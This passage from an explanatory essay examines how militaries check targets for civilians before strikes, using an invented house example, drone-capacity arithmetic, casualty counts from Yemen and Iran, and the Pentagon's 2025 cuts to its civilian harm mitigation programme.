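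The case for recklessness therefore depends heavily on what the commanders knew. CNN's report that they bypassed warnings about old intelligence would support that case, if true. If nobody showed them a warning, they could point to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The 2000 committee thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for that strike, because another agency had given them the wrong information.

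The US government rejected the report. According to Gulf News, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, noting that the administration had withdrawn from the council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. Neither reply described any check that American forces made before the strike. The report also accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity, which makes it harder to dismiss as partisan.

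Lotz also quotes earlier American statements. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee that the Minab attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June, President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". His denial that the children were killed deliberately does not answer the mission's accusation that American forces took a risk they knew about.

The finding is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike that it said killed 22 civilians in the city of Lamerd on the same day. Central Command denies carrying out that strike.

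### How far the duty goes

Suppose the officer in the running example has a free drone ten minutes from the house, and nothing suggests that the man is about to leave or attack anyone. Article 57 would very likely require her to check the house with the drone first, because doing so is practicable and the hour and the address give her reason to expect a family. Querying the phone again would not be an adequate substitute, because she would learn nothing new about any family there. Article 57 also requires her to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

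If the drone shows an empty yard, the law does not specify how many hours the officer must keep watching, which other missions must wait, or how large a risk to the family she may accept. It requires a reasonable decision in the circumstances, and two conscientious officers could decide differently. To judge either decision, a court would need to know where the other drones were that night, what each was doing, and what appeared on the officer's screen, but militaries rarely publish those records.

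## What would a better check consist of, and what would it cost?

The law leaves an officer to decide how long to watch a house and how much doubt about the family she may accept. A military can settle more of this in its own rules, as the United States once did for a small class of strikes. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) governed attacks on terrorism suspects outside war zones. Except in extraordinary circumstances, it required "near certainty" both that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants. Agencies needed procedures for assessing each. A better check could start from these two tests, because they prevent evidence about the target from being used in place of evidence about civilians.

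The guidance also told agencies to use "all reasonably available resources" to identify the target, but that instruction did not cover the people around him. The Nuhanovic Foundation, which works on redress for war victims, objects that the text never explains what near certainty means in practice or how officials judge the evidence. This vagueness matters more as the number of strikes grows. If near certainty means being right 98 times in 100, a programme of ten strikes a year would hit unseen civilians about once in five years, while a campaign of 1,000 strikes in a day would do so about 20 times.

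### What the officer would write down

For the house in the running example, a better check might produce a record like this.

| Question | Vague entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Is the man there? | Target confirmed at home | Phone at the address at 23:04. Camera showed a man entering at 22:50, face not visible |
| Are civilians there? | No civilians seen | Not seen. Yard and front door watched from 19:00 to 23:00; back door and rooms not visible. Eight people normally live here |
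| Which sources are independent? | Blank | The address came from the phone's movements, so the two count as one source. The camera is separate |
| When does this lapse? | Blank | 23:30, unless the watch continues |

A commander can see from the better entries what the check left open, which she could not see from the words "target confirmed". Here the camera is an independent source, but it did not show the man's face, so the record would look the same if his brother had the phone. A commander who noticed this could ask for a view of the man's face or a neighbour's report.

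The entry on civilians needs at least three possible answers besides "seen". An observer should write "seen to be empty" only with positive evidence, such as footage of every exit that shows all eight residents leaving and nobody coming back. If the camera covered only part of the house and nobody appeared, the answer is "not seen". If nobody looked, it is "not checked". A database field for the number of civilians observed would be zero in all three cases.

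The White House already required an agency that proposed capturing a suspect, instead of killing him, to write a profile noting, where appropriate, gaps in the intelligence and reports that contradicted each other. The case for recording the gaps is stronger for a strike, because nobody can correct a mistake by questioning the man afterwards.

### Using estimates to decide where to look

A statistical estimate can help a military decide which houses to watch, but it can't show who is inside. Just Security proposes that militaries test the statistical predictions with drones and intelligence from the ground before strikes, and use reviews after strikes to correct the formula behind them.

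The test would have to compare the model with individual houses. In the invented neighbourhood from the section on Gaza, 40 of the 200 houses held 16 people each and the rest were empty, while the sector model put 3.2 people in every house. If observers could count the people in 20 houses picked at random, they would find about four occupied. The average would be close to the model's figure, but each house would hold either 16 people or none, so the observers would know not to use that figure for any single house.

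Accurately counting the people in 20 houses might take days of watching or an informant on the street. But the houses don't have to be targets, so the work could start before anyone plans a strike.

Larry Lewis, a researcher at CNA, a US defence research organisation, has proposed using software to compare the images used in a collateral damage estimate with newer ones and alert staff to differences. This could reveal a new wall or a row of tents, but not a family that moved in without changing the outside of the building.

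### Twenty drones and 1,000 targets

Suppose a force can keep 20 drones in the air at all times and watches each house for four hours. That gives it 480 drone-hours a day, enough for 120 houses. (It would need a larger fleet than 20, because some aircraft are always flying out, flying back or under repair.)

Checking files takes far fewer resources than watching sites. Suppose a staff member spends an hour on each target, looking up the address, tracing the sources and comparing the entry with a recent image. Checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would then take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could probably find that many for a day. Watching the same 1,000 sites for four hours each would take 167 drones in the air at once, more than eight times as many as the headquarters has.

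A commander can't buy another 147 drones, with crews and analysts, in the week before a war. That is a bigger obstacle than money. If a drone costs $5,000 an hour to fly, a four-hour watch costs $20,000, while a Tomahawk missile costs around $2 million.

With the number of drones fixed, the pace at which staff and software produce targets decides how many go unwatched.

| New targets a day | Watched for four hours | Unwatched |
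|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 (40%) |
| 500 | 120 | 380 (76%) |
| 1,000 | 120 | 880 (88%) |

With 20 drones, the force can watch 120 targets a day, and any beyond that go unwatched. Doubling the drones to 40 would reduce the number of unwatched targets on the busiest day only from 880 to 760. Faster software makes the problem worse unless the force also limits how many targets it approves in a day.

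The force could instead watch more houses for less time. Suppose all 1,000 targets are family homes, civilians are inside 900 of them, and each occupied house has a 25 per cent chance each hour that someone steps into view. Watching 120 houses for four hours each would reveal about 74 families. Spreading the same drone time over all 1,000 houses, at 29 minutes each, would reveal about 116, giving more families a chance of being spared.

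Neither plan would show that a house was empty, though. If nobody appeared in 29 minutes, there would still be an 89 per cent chance that civilians were inside, and after four hours a 74 per cent chance. Even a fairly long watch of a family home is therefore mainly useful for finding reasons to call off the strike. An officer who sees nobody should still plan as if the family is there, which might mean using a smaller weapon, choosing a different hour, or waiting until the man goes out. If the drone then follows him to an empty road, the officer no longer needs to know who is in the house.

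Fixed sites are easier to check, because buildings change slowly and the work can start months ahead. A sensible force would check the files of all its fixed targets well before a war and keep its drones for the places where people come and go.

### When there is no time or no view

A rocket crew will have left long before a drone has watched it for four hours, so a rule that always required four hours would in effect protect the crew and leave the people its rockets are aimed at in danger. For such a target, the officer should use whatever the nearest aircraft can show in the time available, and write "not checked" for any house nobody looked at.

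A man asleep at home is a different case, but waiting still risks losing him. At the earlier rate of 5 per cent an hour, 19 of 100 men would leave during a four-hour watch. Some would escape, and some of those might later kill people, but the drone overhead would see many of the 19 leave and could follow them to a place where a strike would endanger fewer people.

Air defences are a harder problem, because a slow drone over Iran on the first night of the war might not have survived for four hours. Satellites could still photograph the site, and staff could still look it up on a map, but neither would show who was inside. Commanders could postpone some strikes until they had destroyed the air defences, but waiting has a military disadvantage too. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials wanted the opening strikes to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and the Revolutionary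 Guard's navy was high on the list. Since boats that survive the first night can put to sea and buildings can't move, a planner would need a better reason to hit an unchecked building that night than to hit a boat.

Cloud can also block the view, as it did before the al-Jadidah strike in Mosul. If the decision isn't urgent, the officer can wait for better weather. If troops are under fire, she may have to act without seeing much, but she should assume that the surrounding houses are occupied, because bad weather is no reason to think that people have left.

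A watch can also do harm by making an officer too confident. Suppose she would refuse to bomb an unchecked family home, but approves the strike after four hours in which nobody appeared. With a 74 per cent chance that civilians are inside, the check has made their deaths more likely. Writing "not seen" instead of "clear" helps only if it changes what someone does. A military could require her to treat "not seen" at a home as "occupied" and send the decision to a more senior commander. American forces already send decisions up this way when a collateral damage estimate is high.

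That would not fully answer the objection, because according to CNN it was senior commanders who bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strikes on Iran. A form can't make a commander take the doubts on it seriously. A military can only find out whether its commanders do by comparing the records with who died.

### Counting the dead

When a watch misses a family, the record looks the same as it would for an empty house, so a military can't learn its detection probability from the records alone. It could learn something about it without a strike by flying drones over houses where allied troops or informants can count the people inside. But families under bombardment may hide in ways that people in a quiet village do not, and the test doesn't measure how much of a building a bomb will bring down, so the military also has to count the dead after real strikes.

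Investigators can't rely on complaints to choose which strikes to examine, because a family with no survivors may have nobody to complain. A random sample avoids this problem, but it has to be fairly large. If one in 20 strikes on houses recorded as "seen to be empty" killed civilians, investigators who examined 30 of them would still have about a 21 per cent chance of finding no dead civilians. To be reasonably confident that the true figure was below one in 100, they would need to examine about 300 such strikes and find no dead civilians in any of them.

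Just Security suggests sorting the results by weapon, type of building and terrain. That could show, for example, that a four-hour watch works well for farmhouses and badly for blocks of flats. Each group would then need enough cases of its own, so a careful force might need years of records.

The method of counting civilian deaths affects the result. The Pentagon says its strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), while the British monitoring group Airwars counted at least 224 in that year's campaign. CBS News also reported that the Pentagon's assessment involved no site visits or interviews. Airwars may have counted some fighters as civilians, and the Pentagon may have missed people its cameras never showed. Without someone on the ground, it is hard to tell how much each error contributes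 to the gap. A force that used the lower figure to judge its checks would rate them more highly, possibly wrongly.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports that 18 more incidents from the period are still under investigation. In its report to Congress, the Pentagon claimed "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". Human Rights Watch says the administration has stripped the military of capacity to investigate such cases.

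The records are also at risk. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and gathered data on civilian harm, scrapped a database of incidents, according to an unreleased Pentagon document cited in Turse (2026), *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. When Airwars tried to give casualty reports to Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America, the command replied that it lacked the infrastructure to deal with them, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

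### The programme the Pentagon built and cut

The centre was part of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, a set of 11 objectives and 133 actions that the Pentagon published in August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the plan took up 61 of 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies. The plan placed specialists inside the regional commands to review planned strikes and suggest less dangerous ways to carry them out. Some also acted as a "red team", arguing against a proposed strike, which is a useful defence against the false expectations that misled the observers in Kabul.

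Soon after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in 2025, he asked senior commanders whether to cut the civilian protection programme's staff by 65 per cent, reduce it to a small office in Washington, or abolish it. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) found that nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, which kept the most staff, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned in a memo that scaling the programme back would increase the "risk of target misidentification", but the Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant.

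Hegseth then cut it much further than the commanders had advised. The Los Angeles Times reports a cut of roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, with Centcom's team going from ten to one. ProPublica reports a cut from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, with Centcom's team going from 16 to one. The higher figure may be for posts and the lower one for the people filling them, but neither outlet explains the difference.

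Centcom had said it needed at least nine people. At an hour per target, nine people could check 1,000 files in about 14 working days, while one person would need 125. The order to finalise the target list for Iran came in the last days of February, but the DoD Inspector General's report on the campaign, *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), describes months of preparation before the attack. A team of nine could plausibly have done much of the checking in that time. But more staff alone would not have been enough. The Los Angeles Times' sources say commanders also decided not to involve the civilian-harm team in planning.

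The whole programme cost about $80 million a year before the cuts, officials told ProPublica. The Iran campaign had cost an estimated $33.4 billion by 29 June, an average of $80 million every seven hours. Munitions accounted for $22.3 billion of that total.

Software has taken over some of the work. Truthout, relaying The Intercept, reports that service members now use Maven and another system, AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of targets. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official calling Maven a "better layer of protection". Maven may well compare files faster than a small team, but that was already the easy part of the check, and speeding it up doesn't provide another drone to watch a house.

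At the end of 2024, before the cuts, the Pentagon's inspector general began evaluating how well the department was carrying out the 2022 plan. Its May 2026 report found that the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the end of fiscal year 2025 (DoD Inspector General, 2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the department had been making progress until 2025, then began shutting down parts of the plan although Hegseth had announced no decision. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the inspector general said the department "may not comply" with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires.

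Critics thought this too mild. The centre's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the evaluation was a "whitewash", and according to an analysis in Just Security, the Pentagon is breaking the law. The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Congress that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. A reorganisation could explain why staff moved, but it does not easily explain why the department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law requiring the centre.

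The Pentagon may now restore part of the programme. In April 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a version with 70 full-time staff and new teams in every regional command. ProPublica reports that the commanders support it. Divided evenly among the 11 commands that answered Hegseth's poll, 70 people would give each about six, fewer than the nine Centcom called its minimum. The centre would also need some of the 70.

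The signs since then are mixed. In September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had helped found the group that met (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). In October, Centcom hosted its own symposium on the subject with technical experts and some foreign allies, according to The Straits Times.

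Congress may press harder from January. In May, the Democrat Adam Smith told Driscoll, "you are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm". Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).
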